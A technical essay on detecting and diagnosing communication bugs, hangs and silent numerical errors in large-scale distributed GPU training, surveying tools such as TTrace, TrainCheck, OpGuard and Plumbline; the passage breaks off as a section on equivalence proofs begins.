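Suppose a bug appears on average once per million GPU-hours. Eight GPUs would take 125,000 hours, or about 14 years, to accumulate a million GPU-hours. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs for 54 days, or 21.2 million GPU-hours, so the bug would appear about 21 times on average in a job that size. A tester needs about three million GPU-hours for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the bug at least once, which would take 43 years on eight GPUs or just under eight days on 16,384.

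One per million is a realistic rate. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* attributes 7.1 per cent of the interruptions in Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs to software bugs. At that job's overall rate of interruptions, this makes 0.85 per million GPU-hours for all software bugs together. Any single bug would be rarer. (Another 9 per cent of the interruptions were watchdog timeouts, some of which may also have come from bugs.)

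The assumption behind the arithmetic, that every GPU-hour carries the same small, independent chance of failure, is false for many bugs. If it were true, a thousand GPUs running for one hour would be as good a test as one GPU running for a thousand hours.

Some bugs need two unlikely events at once. Pan and colleagues simulated jobs in which ranks occasionally called collectives in the wrong order. In one simulation, each of 64 GPUs had a single queue and made 1,600 calls per run. With one call in ten million out of order, 1.1 per cent of runs deadlocked. That is close to the share of runs expected to contain an out-of-order call if the errors are independent (64 × 1,600 calls at one in ten million gives 1.0 per cent). In another simulation, the GPUs had as many queues as they needed, so a deadlock also required badly timed waits for a whole GPU to finish its work. Doubling the frequency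 of these waits raised the share of deadlocked runs from 1.16 to 6.56 per cent. The deadlock rate in a test with few waits is therefore a poor guide to the rate in a job with many.

Other bugs may depend on how long a single run lasts. In *Collective operations timeout on dual spark during distributed training*, an April 2026 thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, the owner of two DGX Sparks (small NVIDIA computers with one GPU each) reported that training failed after 36 to 72 hours. In the posted log, rank 0 timed out at collective number 1,155,874, which rank 1 had never joined. The owner said either machine could be the one that dropped out. If the trigger is the number of collectives in one run, a nine-minute test would not reach it on any number of GPUs, even though a thousand GPUs would run for as many GPU-hours in that time as the two Sparks did in 72 hours.

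Nobody in the thread established what triggered the failure. One person replied that NCCL's memory had become corrupted after about 1.1 million collectives, and that rank 1 had crashed instead of joining the next one. Rank 0 waited 30 minutes before giving up, and the same person noted that rank 1 was still running at that point, so the explanation is incomplete at best. The log shows that two GPUs were enough to cause the failure, and that a test lasting a few hours would have passed.

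*Operating Multi-Node Full Fine-Tuning on NVIDIA B300* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug at Samsung SDS that appeared at a fixed point near the end of the run. The team trained a model with 33 billion weights on 16 GPUs and gave every rank the same number of text records, but the records varied in length. After the program packed them into blocks of 2,048 tokens, rank 3 had 30,835 blocks and rank 11 had 30,888, a difference of 0.17 per cent. After about five hours, rank 3 ran out of data, left the training loop and entered an all-reduce meant to synchronise all the ranks before saving the model. The other 15 ranks were still training and had entered a reduce-scatter.

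All 16 GPUs hung for three hours while the standard monitoring tool showed them as 100 per cent busy. Kim and colleagues do not explain why the hang outlasted the watchdog's limit, which was apparently ten minutes. The hang and the lost training took up about 130 GPU-hours. A short test could not have caught the bug, even on a thousand GPUs, because it would have stopped before any rank ran out of data. Someone with no GPUs could have caught it by counting the blocks. The ranks now compare their counts before training starts and all use the smallest, which discards 0.085 per cent of the data. The engineers also run a set of checks before each launch, including one of the block counts, which takes 2.7 seconds.

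### Why a rerun often finds nothing

After a hang, an engineer will usually run the job again and watch more closely. If a bug occurs once per million GPU-hours, a day's rerun on eight GPUs has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of triggering it. A rerun on the full cluster is more likely to trigger it, but the order of events also depends on other network traffic and on which machines are slow that day.

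Adding log messages can make a timing bug disappear, because writing a message takes time and a short delay on one rank can change which of two events comes first. Pan and colleagues cite a PyTorch bug report in which a process got stuck reserving main memory just after starting some collectives. Adding a pause between the two steps stopped the hang. The reservation had to wait for all work on the GPU to finish, so the pause probably gave the collectives time to complete first. A log message in the same place might have had the same effect.

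Heavier monitoring changes the timing more. *Mycroft* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found in tests that NPKit, a tool that records events inside collectives, cut communication speed by two-thirds. Engineers who rerun a job also often turn on a debugging option that makes the CPU wait for each GPU program to finish before launching the next. This removes much of the overlap that races need, so a race like the one in ZeRO++ might never occur with the option on.

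Even hardware faults can be hard to reproduce. At ByteDance, a GPU became defective during training, and all ranks got stuck almost simultaneously without any error message. The job timed out after ten minutes, and engineers could not tell which machine was at fault. Deng and colleagues write that the engineers then ran various test programs, but reproduced the problem only after training GPT-2, a small language model, on several machines for more than six hours.

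A clean rerun is therefore weak evidence that a bug is gone. A tester can get much stronger evidence by forcing the ranks through the possible orders one by one. The section on imitating a large cluster covers this method.

### Code that runs only after a failure

Some communication code runs only when hardware breaks. A single server may go months without a failure, but the largest clusters have several an hour.

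| Job | Reported interruptions | Average time between them | Per million GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 16,384 GPUs | 419 in 54 days | 3.1 hours | 20 |
| Later Meta job, about 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day | 2.6 hours | 12 |
| Meta, 100,000 GPUs | One every 18 minutes | 18 minutes | 33 |

The count for Llama 3 comes from Deng and colleagues, who quote Meta, and the other two rates come from Meta's paper on training with 100,000 GPUs. The last column nearly triples between 32,000 GPUs and 100,000, although it would be the same for similar hardware if failures were independent. Meta's paper doesn't explain the increase. The larger cluster spans several buildings, so it has more network equipment that can fail, and the two figures may also measure different things. Failures cluster within a job too. On the 32,000 GPUs, 37 interruptions involved numerical errors, and Meta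 traced all of them to seven machines.

Restarting the whole job after each failure takes up to ten minutes on 100,000 GPUs, which leaves eight of every 18 minutes (44 per cent) for training. Meta therefore built a system that keeps training while it repairs the broken part. It divides the cluster into 10 to 20 replicas, each with thousands of GPUs and a complete copy of the model. Inside a replica, the GPUs use NCCL as usual. The replicas communicate through only one collective, an all-reduce that adds up their gradients in each training step. Meta wrote its own fault-tolerant version of this all-reduce, in which the CPUs control which replicas take part and the GPUs move and add the numbers.

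*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* describes a way to keep training after a GPU fails. In the shrink phase, the failed GPU's replica drops out and the others continue with a smaller all-reduce. In the grow phase, a new group of about 4,000 GPUs joins once working machines are available to replace the broken ones. The paper reports that a failure stalls training for three minutes instead of ten, which raises the share of time spent on useful training to 80 per cent.

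A failure is difficult to handle in the middle of the all-reduce. Suppose four replicas are at step 99 and a GPU in replica 0 fails after replica 1 has received all its gradients but before replicas 2 and 3 have. The surviving GPUs detect the failure after 60 seconds without a response. In each surviving replica, rank 0 then checks whether the other ranks have finished the exchange. All the ranks in replica 1 have finished, so replica 1 updates its weights and moves on to step 100. Replicas 2 and 3 each have at least one rank that hasn't finished, so they discard their gradients and prepare to repeat step 99.

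Before the next step, the replicas compare step numbers, which show that replicas 2 and 3 are behind. These two copy replica 1's weights from the end of step 99 while replica 1 trains on step 100. They contribute zeros to that step's gradient all-reduce, which gives them replica 1's gradients. All three replicas then make the same update and are identical again.

To test this code, someone would have to bring about at least these situations:

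- A GPU fails before the all-reduce, during it and after it.
- The failed GPU is rank 0 of its replica, which does the asking.
- Some ranks of a surviving replica have finished the exchange and others have not.
- One surviving replica has moved on to the next step while another has to repeat the last one.
- The error is temporary, such as a timeout, and the code should try again.
- The error is permanent, such as a faulty network card, and the rank should stop.
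- The GPU has more work queued behind the failed all-reduce, which the code must cancel.
- A returning replica contributes zeros. If the code then divided the sum by the number of replicas present instead of the number that had trained, the update would be too small and no error would appear.
- A returning replica takes longer than one step to copy the weights, so the others have to wait.
- Another GPU fails during the recovery. At one failure every 18 minutes, the chance of this within a three-minute stall is about 15 per cent.

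Very few of these situations need a large cluster. Three replicas of two GPUs each would be enough to reproduce most of them. In that setup, one replica loses a GPU, another finishes the exchange, and the third has one rank that has finished and one that has not. The tester also needs a way to cause failures at a chosen moment, known as fault injection. Chance failures on a large cluster are a poor substitute because nobody controls when they happen. Meta's measurement of recovery at full scale was a single experiment on 98,000 GPUs.

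This kind of code is no longer limited to companies of Meta's size. Zhang and colleagues report that NCCL 2.29 introduced a feature for changing a communicator's members, and NVIDIA's documentation lists functions to shrink and grow a communicator. Many users of these functions will have clusters that rarely fail, so their recovery code will rarely run.

Programmers often use much simpler recovery code, wrapping the training loop in a handler meant to catch errors and shut the job down cleanly. This can fail too. If one rank hits an error and its handler calls a collective while the other ranks are in a different one, the job can deadlock instead of exiting. PyTorch lists this among the causes of timeouts at Meta, along with handlers that ignore the error and continue training.

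Before each transfer in VCCL, the receiver sends the sender a message that it is ready. If a network port fails after that message but before the data arrives, the sender eventually gets an error but the receiver doesn't. To the receiver, the dead link looks the same as a sender that is still waiting for its own data. Zhang and colleagues therefore made the receiver repeat its message after a time limit. If the repeat fails, VCCL switches to a backup connection. A test that unplugs a cable between two transfers would never run this code.

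### Finding the rank that caused a hang

When a collective times out, the first rank to report it is rarely the cause. Suppose four GPUs combine tensor and data parallelism. Ranks 0 and 1 form one tensor group, and ranks 2 and 3 form the other. Ranks 0 and 2 hold the same part of the model and sum their gradients in one data group, and ranks 1 and 3 do the same in another. At the end of the backward pass, each rank must run a final all-reduce in its tensor group and then one in its data group. Just before these, rank 3 gets stuck writing a file.

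| Rank | Tensor all-reduce | Data all-reduce |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Completed with rank 1 | Started, waiting for rank 2 |
| 1 | Completed with rank 0 | Started, waiting for rank 3 |
| 2 | Started, waiting for rank 3 | Scheduled, not started |
| 3 | Missing | Missing |

Ranks 0, 1 and 2 start waiting within a fraction of a second of one another. Their watchdogs check only at intervals, so any of the three may report first. If rank 0 does, its error message identifies the data all-reduce it shares with rank 2, but both of those ranks are healthy, and rank 3 isn't in that group.

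PyTorch's flight recorder collects the information in this table. Each rank keeps a list of its recent collectives in main memory, with each one's type, size, state (missing, scheduled, started or completed) and the place in the program that called it. When one rank times out, it alerts the others over a separate network channel, and every rank saves its list. A program then lines up the lists by each collective's sequence number and looks for mismatches. In the Samsung SDS case, the recorder confirmed the mismatch between rank 3 and the rest.

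At Meta, almost all timeouts happen because ranks have fallen out of sync, so a longer time limit would not help. More than 60 per cent of timeouts start on the CPU, for example when one rank runs out of data or takes a different path through the program. Network and hardware faults cause 20 to 30 per cent.

When a job with thousands of ranks stalls, someone also has to work out which collective stalled first. NCCL has had a diagnostic system since version 2.24, but Si and colleagues found that it did not adequately separate the original failure from the ones that followed, or record whether a collective had started on the GPU. They added a tool called CollTrace to NCCLX to do both, and it also records the network transfers. In their analysis program, they assume that the job has been stuck long enough for everything that could finish to have finished. They also assume that a collective that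 hasn't started on some rank is waiting for the one running there.

These rules produce a wait-for graph, which has an arrow from each stalled collective to the one it is waiting for. In the example, the data all-reduce of ranks 0 and 2 waits for the tensor all-reduce of ranks 2 and 3, because rank 2 is still running the latter. That tensor all-reduce waits for no other collective, and neither does the data all-reduce of ranks 1 and 3, so the search continues inside both. A second graph, of ranks rather than collectives, leads to rank 3 in both cases.

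Meta's system collects data from all GPUs every 5 to 20 seconds and completes this analysis in under five seconds, even for jobs on 32,000 GPUs or more. Meta's engineers tested it by deliberately causing about 1,500 hangs. It identified the right server in 97.8 per cent of them and included the right server on a short list in the rest. The test jobs used only hundreds of GPUs each, so accuracy on the largest jobs may differ.

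If every rank has joined a collective and it still stalls, the cause lies within the operation itself. ByteDance's Mycroft tool counts how much data each GPU has prepared, how much its network card has sent and how much has arrived. In a ring, one slow rank delays its neighbour, which delays the next, until the whole group finishes late. Timing only the whole operation would make all the ranks look equally slow, but the counters show where the data first fell behind. In ByteDance's clusters, Mycroft detected 90 per cent of anomalies within 15 seconds, and in 60 per cent of cases it identified the GPU responsible within 20 seconds.

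These tools lead engineers to a machine or a line of code, but someone still has to work out what went wrong there. If the bug never recurs, the records from that run may be the only evidence, and an outside auditor would have to get them from whoever runs the cluster.

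## Wrong results that raise no error, and how small runs expose them

A hang stops the job, so someone looks for the cause. A silent error produces no message, so the job keeps running and the model learns from wrong numbers. Engineers may discover the error weeks later, when the finished model performs badly, or they may never discover it. Wen and colleagues cite a study of 1,000 fixed bugs in four deep-learning frameworks, in which 24.3 per cent of the bugs gave wrong results without a crash.

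*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a silent error in BLOOM, a 176-billion-weight language model that Hugging Face trained on 384 GPUs in 2022. Tensor parallelism split most of the model's layers across GPUs, but every GPU in a tensor group kept its own copy of the small normalisation layers. Before each update, the optimizer was supposed to clip the gradients, meaning scale down any that were too large. A bug in DeepSpeed made it clip the copied layers' gradients only on the first GPU, so the copies received different updates and drifted apart.

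The loss, which measures the error in the model's predictions, looked normal, and nobody noticed the bug for ten days. The damage appears when someone merges the pieces of the model into one file, because the file can hold only one version of each copied layer. Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small model on eight ranks. After 4,000 steps, merging the copies raised the loss on test text by 4.67 per cent.

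The BLOOM bug needed only two GPUs to appear. Most silent errors come from ordinary software mistakes like this one. Of the 88 that Jiang and colleagues studied, 32 per cent came from the user's own code and 32 per cent from the training framework. Another 12 per cent came from mathematical routines, 12 per cent from hardware or its drivers, and 8 per cent from compilers.

### Faulty chips

A defective chip can also give wrong results without an error message, with much the same symptoms as a software bug. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 such GPUs at ByteDance. In one case, engineers started ten runs from the same saved state. The loss jumped in runs 1 and 2 but not in runs 3 and 4, and it jumped again in runs 5, 6, 8 and 9, at different steps. Most software bugs would have caused the jump at the same step each time.

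Standard stress tests missed more than 60 per cent of the defective GPUs, because a fault may appear only with particular data. Some GPUs gave a wrong result every time the engineers reran the work that had first made them suspect a fault, while others did so as rarely as once in 100 million reruns. Many had worked properly when new, and about 40 per cent of the faults first appeared around a year after installation.

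To find a faulty GPU, Zheng and colleagues give two copies of the model the same batch and fix the order of every calculation. Their results should then match to the last bit, so any difference points to a hardware fault. This comparison can't reveal most software bugs, because both copies run the same code and produce the same wrong result.

A small test on other machines can miss a fault in one machine's hardware. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure that occurred on 1,024 machines but not in a replay on 512, because the replay left out the machine with the faulty chip. A code audit can't rule out such faults, so the cluster's operator has to watch for them.

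### Why two correct runs can disagree

Rounding also makes runs differ, usually harmlessly. Splitting a sum across GPUs changes the order of addition, and, as in the ring all-reduce, that order can affect the total.

BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training, keeps only eight significant binary digits, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. If a single GPU adds 256, 1 and 1 from left to right, the total is 256. If a second GPU holds the two 1s and adds them first, the total is 258, the exact answer. A test that required the parallel program to match the single GPU bit for bit would reject the more accurate result. GPUs often add in a 32-bit format with 24 significant binary digits, which makes the differences much smaller, but the same problem starts at 16,777,216.

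Many things affect the order of addition. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) explains that each kind of parallelism splits the sums at different points, and that the number of micro-batches also changes where they are split. NCCL then combines the partial sums in an order that depends on whether it uses a ring or a tree. Inside a GPU, some programs let threads add to a shared total as they finish, so the same job can give different answers on the same machine. According to *Purlin* (2026), some NVIDIA hardware adds the numbers in the network, in an order that NVIDIA apparently doesn't specify. Engineers can keep the order the same on one machine, but *OPEN-1B* (2026) points out that a different type of processor may still add in another order.

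Harmless differences can take up a lot of an engineer's time. Zhou and colleagues list a case at ByteDance in which two runs disagreed after a reduce-scatter. Engineers took three days to establish that the only cause was that NCCL had arranged the GPUs differently and so added the values in a different order.

Some communication code can still be tested exactly. As *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (2026) notes, a gather only joins pieces together, so there is no rounding and the result must match bit for bit. The same is true of an all-to-all or a message between two pipeline stages. Sums of small whole numbers are exact too, so if rank 0 contributes 1, rank 1 contributes 2 and so on up to rank 7, an all-reduce must give 36 on all eight ranks.

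Rhyner and colleagues found a way to make sums exact in real training of models that calculate with 4-bit numbers. These numbers have so few digits that the products in a sum are all whole multiples of one small unit. If the absolute values of the products add up to less than 2²⁴ units, every partial sum fits into a 32-bit number without rounding, so the order of addition doesn't change the result. On their data, 99.2 per cent of matrix multiplication results met this condition. Their software, CertiSum, checks the condition as it runs and uses a slower exact method when it isn't met.

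In tests of 200 steps on a model with 8 billion weights, CertiSum gave identical bits on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs and, on the AMD GPUs, under different kinds of parallelism. Each step took 11.8 to 60.5 per cent longer with the larger inputs tested, which is a lot of extra time for a whole training run but acceptable for a short audit. A few developers, such as those of ForgeTrain, a training engine written by AI, require identical bits on a smaller scale. Most testers have to accept small differences and decide how large a harmless one can be.

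### A gradient summed twice

Wen and colleagues found a typical silent communication bug in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model. Its attention layers include a few query-normalisation weights, which the training framework copies to all eight GPUs in a tensor group. Each GPU computes a partial gradient for these weights from its own part of the layer. The framework should have summed the partial gradients with one all-reduce, but it ran the all-reduce twice.

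Suppose the eight GPUs compute 0.1, 0.3, −0.2, 0.4, 0, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 for one of the weights. The first all-reduce correctly gives every GPU the total, 1.0. The second adds up eight copies of that total, so every GPU ends up with 8.0. Comparing the GPUs' results would not reveal the error, because they all hold the same wrong number.

The bug multiplies the gradient by the size of the tensor group. On a single GPU that size is one, so the bug has no effect, but on two GPUs the gradient is twice as large as it should be. Two GPUs are enough to find the bug if the tester has the correct gradient to compare with.

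The loss still falls because the gradient points in the right direction. With the simplest optimizer, which changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, the bug would multiply the learning rate of these weights by eight. Training would become unstable only if that made the steps too large. These weights are also a tiny part of the model, and the rest would still learn at the normal rate.

Adam, the type of optimizer that most large models use, conceals even more of the error. For each weight, it keeps a running average of the gradient, m, and a running average of the gradient's square, v. Leaving aside a correction in the first steps, it changes the weight by

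learning rate × m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If every gradient is eight times too large, m is eight times too large and v is 64 times too large. The square root of v is then also eight times too large, and the two eights cancel. What remains is m / (√v + ε/8), so the bug only makes ε smaller. With a steady gradient of 0.001 and a typical ε of 10⁻⁸, the update changes by less than a thousandth of a per cent.

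The cancellation is incomplete in several situations:

- The gradient is smaller than ε. With a steady gradient of 10⁻⁹, the update would be 4.9 times too large.
- The optimizer clips the gradients. Suppose it limits their combined length to 1, and they have exactly that length, with these weights contributing 0.1. The bug raises the combined length to about 1.28, so clipping shrinks all the model's gradients to 78 per cent. Adam cancels this too if it is the same at every step, but usually it varies.
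- The factor changes during the run. If engineers resume training with a different tensor-group size, v usually adjusts more slowly than m, and the updates are the wrong size for a while.
- Only part of a gradient is too large. If a weight's gradient combines two sources and the code counts one of them eight times, the result can even have the wrong sign.

The bug in DeepSeek-V4-Flash may have done little damage with Adam. But the same mistake elsewhere could do more, and it would not show clearly in the loss or the size of the updates. To catch it, a tester has to compare the gradients before the optimizer uses them.

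### Comparing every step of the calculation

TTrace, a testing tool since renamed nnTrace, compares the intermediate results of a parallel program with those of a trusted reference, normally the same model on one GPU. It needs only one training step.

Both programs must start with the same numbers, although the parallel one holds them in pieces. TTrace gives each tensor (a block of numbers, such as a layer's weights) a standard name and uses that name to seed a random number generator. The reference program receives the complete tensor from the generator, and the parallel program receives slices of the same tensor. During the step, TTrace records the activations, gradients and updated weights in both programs, then rejoins the slices. If two ranks should hold the same copy but don't, it reports the mismatch immediately.

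TTrace's developers analysed how rounding errors spread to decide how far the joined tensors may differ from the reference. They assumed that a small change in a layer's input changes its output by at most C times as much, where C is close to 1. Each layer then adds about one rounding error and passes on the earlier ones at nearly the same size, so after L layers the expected difference is roughly L times a single rounding error. For gradients, the bound grows by a factor of C with each layer they pass back through. If C is 1.01, 128 layers multiply an error by about 3.6, but if C is 1.1, by nearly 200,000. The developers proved that C is likely to be close to 1 for freshly initialised transformer layers, the kind in most language models.

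To set the tolerance, TTrace runs the reference a second time with the input changed by about one rounding error and records how much each tensor changes. A correct parallel program should differ from the reference by a similar amount. In tests with models of up to 128 layers, harmless differences stayed near the size of one rounding error, while two bugs that the developers examined closely caused differences about 100 times as large.

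One of these bugs affected only the embedding, the first layer, which turns tokens into numbers. The error was large in the next few layers but shrank as it passed through the correct layers after them, so a comparison of final outputs might have missed it. The loss took more than 4,000 steps, or six hours and 40 minutes, to drift 3 per cent from its correct value, but TTrace found the bug in 54 seconds.

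TTrace detected all 11 known bugs it was tested on in Megatron-LM and an NVIDIA library that works with it. It also found three new bugs, which NVIDIA confirmed, when run on the latest versions with many combinations of parallelism. Six of the 14 bugs involved a collective that was missing, came at the wrong time or used the wrong group of GPUs. The default test machine was one server with eight GPUs.

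TTrace did less well on harder cases. When Zhou and colleagues ran it on 20 bugs from ByteDance's production jobs, it flagged 11. Only four of the 20 jobs could run on a single GPU, so they supplied a multi-GPU reference for the other 16. TTrace missed very small errors, which fell within its tolerance, and bugs that depended on timing. Recording so much data also slowed the program enough to make some races harder to reproduce. The bugs were unusually difficult, because ByteDance's engineers had already failed to solve them by simpler means. Zhou and colleagues also had a competing tool of their own, OpGuard.

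OpGuard compares two runs bit for bit, so it needs no tolerance. It first holds constant everything that can legitimately change the order of addition, including NCCL's choice of algorithm, and treats any remaining difference as a probable bug. It led engineers to the cause in all 20 cases. In one, a race in a PyTorch routine corrupted a few numbers on one GPU, and the error at first changed the loss by only 0.00001. Engineers had searched for the cause for five days without success. But OpGuard checks a training run against another run, often of an earlier version of the same code, so it can't detect a mistake that both runs share.

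### Learning the rules from good runs

TrainCheck, the tool that Jiang, Zhou and colleagues built at the University of Michigan, records programs that work properly, such as official tutorials, and infers rules that a new program should also follow. It therefore doesn't need a second run for comparison. The rules take five general forms. For example, a rule can require two values to always be equal, one function to run during another, or certain functions to run in a fixed order.

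TrainCheck can infer a rule that would have caught the BLOOM bug by comparing three records. The first two are copies of the same normalisation weights on tensor ranks 0 and 1, and their values are equal. The third is from a layer split by tensor parallelism, and its values differ from both. The first candidate rule, that all weights must be equal, holds for the first two records but fails for the other two pairs. TrainCheck then looks for conditions that separate the passing pair from the failing ones, and discards the rule if there are none. Here it finds that two weights must be equal if they have the same name, are on different tensor ranks and are not split.

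In the recorded runs, the guess that weights are equal failed 38 times for every time it held, because tensor parallelism splits most of the weights across GPUs. A tool that kept only the rules that usually hold would have discarded this one, but it has no exceptions when its conditions are met. In a test of the BLOOM bug, the faulty clipping first ran in the second training step, and TrainCheck reported it in the third.

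Jiang and colleagues tested TrainCheck on 20 real silent errors. It detected 18, all within one step of the fault occurring. Tools that check for unusual values in the loss and similar measurements detected two between them. Of the two errors TrainCheck missed, one made training stop too early because the program had miscalculated the number of steps. The other corrupted a saved copy of the model without affecting training.

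TrainCheck also helped find six new bugs in open-source libraries. Two of these made communication between GPUs hang, so its rules can reveal problems other than wrong numbers.

Every rule in these tests came from a run with at most four GPUs and 100 steps. The rule for BLOOM came from a run on two GPUs, although the original job used 384. A rule that copies must be equal applies to any number of ranks, so a company could learn it on a small machine and check it throughout a full-size run. The checks usually slowed training by less than 2 per cent, but by 60 per cent in the worst case, which was a very small model. The largest machine in the experiments had eight GPUs, so the slowdown on thousands is unknown.

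When TrainCheck had learned from five or six similar programs, fewer than 2 per cent of its rules gave a false alarm on programs without known bugs. The rate changed little when the rules were applied to other kinds of program, except for rules learned from small image-classification programs, where it rose from 0.65 to 2.62 per cent. Even a low rate can leave an engineer with many reports to sort through. In one search for a new bug, using rules from a single example program, TrainCheck reported 100 violations, of which 48 were irrelevant.

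TrainCheck probably would not catch the gradient that was summed twice. It stores only a short fingerprint of each tensor, which shows whether two tensors are equal but not whether one is eight times the other. All eight GPUs hold the same wrong gradient, so a rule that the copies must be equal is still satisfied. TrainCheck also records only Python code, so it can't record what happens inside NCCL.

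### Checking each part against an independent reference

TTrace's reference often shares code with the program under test. If a framework's developers misunderstand a new model, their single-GPU version will contain the same mistake as the parallel one. Plumbline, the Amazon system that Wen and colleagues described in November 2026, avoids this by taking its references from outside the code under test. It checks each part of a training run separately.

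| Part of the run | Reference | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Collectives | The result that follows from the operation's definition | Exact on every rank |
| Training data | Text and labels built with the model's official template | Exact for every row |
| Saving and resuming | Each rank's state just after saving | Identical bits |
| Optimizer step | The same loss and update, recalculated with more digits | Exact, or within a bound for rounding |
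| Gradients in one training step | The model's own published code | Within four times the measured noise |
| Whole run | The published training recipe | The run follows the recipe and stays stable |

The one-step training check is the most useful one for communication code that runs inside the model. It uses the first few layers of the released model, enough to include every type of layer. The framework trains these layers for one step on GPUs, using the kinds of parallelism the user has chosen. The model's published code, usually from Hugging Face, processes the same text on a CPU in 32-bit numbers. It handles each document separately and does not divide the work, so it shares neither GPU routines nor communication code with the framework.

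Plumbline groups the weights by component, such as attention or the experts. For each group it calculates

s = ‖g − r‖ / ‖r‖

where g is the list of gradients from the framework, r is the list from the reference, and ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of the squares. If every gradient is 1 per cent too large, s is 0.01. If every gradient is eight times too large, s is 7.

The tolerance depends on two measurements of noise. F₁ is the value of s between two identical runs of the framework's standard recipe. F₂ is its value between two runs of the reference, one in BF16 and one in 32-bit numbers. A group fails if

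s > 4 × max(F₁, F₂)

For example, if F₁ is 0.2 per cent and F₂ is 0.5 per cent, the gradients may differ from the reference by up to 2 per cent.

Checking gradients in groups can hide an error that affects only a small part of a group. If the query-normalisation gradients make up a fraction f of the attention group's total length, and everything else is right, counting them eight times gives s = 7f. With a tolerance of 2 per cent, Plumbline would catch the mistake only if f is more than about 0.3 per cent. It caught this mistake in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but could miss a similar one in weights whose gradients make up a smaller fraction of their group's length.

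Wen and colleagues checked whether four was a sensible multiple using results for three models on three frameworks. Where they knew of no defect, s was at most 3.44 times the larger noise measurement, and in the steps that failed because of a known defect, it was at least 4.35 times. The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because any defect that kept the ratio below four would have passed the check and dropped out of the comparison. Where a tolerance might hide a fault, Plumbline adds that fault to a copy of the data and counts the check as passed only if it detects the fault.

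A coding agent runs the checks and looks for the causes of failures, but it can't change the rules for passing. A human approves its plans and confirms each problem.

### What Plumbline found

In September and October 2026, Amazon used Plumbline on five newly released models in three frameworks and found 61 problems, 32 of which were silent.

| What went wrong | Problems | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| The training text or labels differed from the official version | 12 | 11 |
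| A layer failed under parallelism, with packed documents or with a different GPU routine | 14 | 6 |
| Training failed at certain text lengths | 9 | 1 |
| The optimizer lost updates or applied them wrongly | 7 | 4 |
| A resumed run differed from the saved state | 5 | 5 |
| Converting the model between file formats changed it | 10 | 5 |
| A job on several nodes hung or failed to start | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 61 | 32 |

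The checks against a reference were the first to find 29 of the 32 silent problems. The agent found two more by reading the code, and the whole-run check found one. At least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that passed the whole-run check. That check was better at finding faults that stopped or destabilised training, and it was the first to find 21 problems in all.

In one case, the software that loaded gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model, swapped the rows and columns of a weight matrix in all 32 experts of each layer. The matrices were square, so the swap didn't change their shape. Training began with a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, but the loss fell and the run passed the whole-run check, which doesn't test the size of the loss. In another case, the optimizer stored weights in BF16 and added very small updates to them. Rounding erased most of the updates, like the 1 added to 256. Of the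 sampled weights that should have changed in a step, 92 per cent kept their old value, but the loss looked normal.

Most of the faults that silently made these models learn the wrong thing had nothing to do with communication, so an auditor who checked only the communication code would have missed them. The double all-reduce is one of six silent problems in the second row of the table, and some of the others came from packed documents or GPU routines.

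The checks can also help explain a failure in a larger job. When Amazon trained DeepSeek-V4-Flash on eight nodes with rows of up to 4,914 tokens, the GPUs in the last pipeline stage ran out of memory. Each had tried to allocate hundreds of gigabytes at once. The check of one training step reproduced the failure on a single node in about three minutes, and the failure also occurred with other kinds of parallelism. The likely cause was therefore the length of the text, rather than a fault in the pipeline or in the communication between nodes.

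The agent then read the code and found an operation in the attention layer that needed far too much memory during the backward pass. For b rows of L tokens, with n stored attention entries per row, it reserved space for (b × L) × (b × n) × 512 numbers. If n equaled L, four rows of 4,914 tokens would need about 396 GB, and doubling their length would quadruple that. After accounting for how memory sizes are rounded up, the formula matched all 16 memory requests logged in the two runs. Finding the cause took about half an hour on one node.

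### What these methods miss

A new model may have no reference implementation to compare against. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had no Hugging Face version when Amazon tested it, so Plumbline could not check its layers. Wen and colleagues considered using the code that runs the finished model, but that covers only the forward pass. They could also compare each kind of parallelism with the framework's standard settings, which would reveal some communication bugs but not a mistake they share. For new layers, an auditor may have to write a slow, simple version from the model's description, which could also contain mistakes.

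Other faults appear only with the full model or after many steps. A small error may build up between ranks over thousands of steps, or a buffer may be overwritten only when memory is nearly full. Plumbline's one-step check can't find these. Its longer runs use the full model, but the main ones last 100 steps, and the system checks only that they follow the recipe and remain stable. It also compares each run with an earlier accepted one and records the result, but doesn't yet use that comparison to decide whether the run passes.

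Wen and colleagues validated training on 1 to 16 nodes with eight GPUs each, for a maximum of 128 GPUs. A communication bug that needs more ranks than that would pass every check. One example is a memory position that overflows only with 2,049 ranks, if the wrong memory holds plausible numbers. Another is a fault in an algorithm that NCCL selects only for large jobs, unless the tester forces NCCL to use it on a small one.

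A larger test isn't always more sensitive, though. Suppose an all-reduce loses one rank's contribution, and all ranks have similar gradients. With eight ranks the total is 12.5 per cent too small, which a test with a 2 per cent tolerance would catch. With 12,288 ranks it is only 0.008 per cent too small, and the same test would miss it. A small test is therefore better if the bug occurs at any size. If it occurs only at full size, even the cluster's owner would probably miss it by comparing gradients, and would need an exact test, such as adding the whole numbers 1 to 12,288. That test should use an integer format, because the sum is 75,503,616 and 32-bit floating point can't represent every whole number up to that size exactly.

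Timing bugs are also hard to catch. Comparing a single step reveals a race only if operations happen to run in the wrong order during that step, and even then, an error in a few numbers may fall within the tolerance. TrainCheck can monitor a job for weeks, but it would report the race only if the damage broke one of its rules, for example by making two copies differ.

None of the three tools deliberately causes hardware failures, so they would not normally run the code that handles them. Comparing results with a reference could reveal a wrong gradient after a replica drops out, but only if the tester also uses fault injection.

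## Proving that a parallel program matches the single-GPU one

Comparing the gradients of two runs requires a tolerance, and the comparison can miss an error that the chosen input doesn't trigger. A proof of equivalence avoids both problems. If f is the model written for a single GPU and g is the version split across many, the proof shows that

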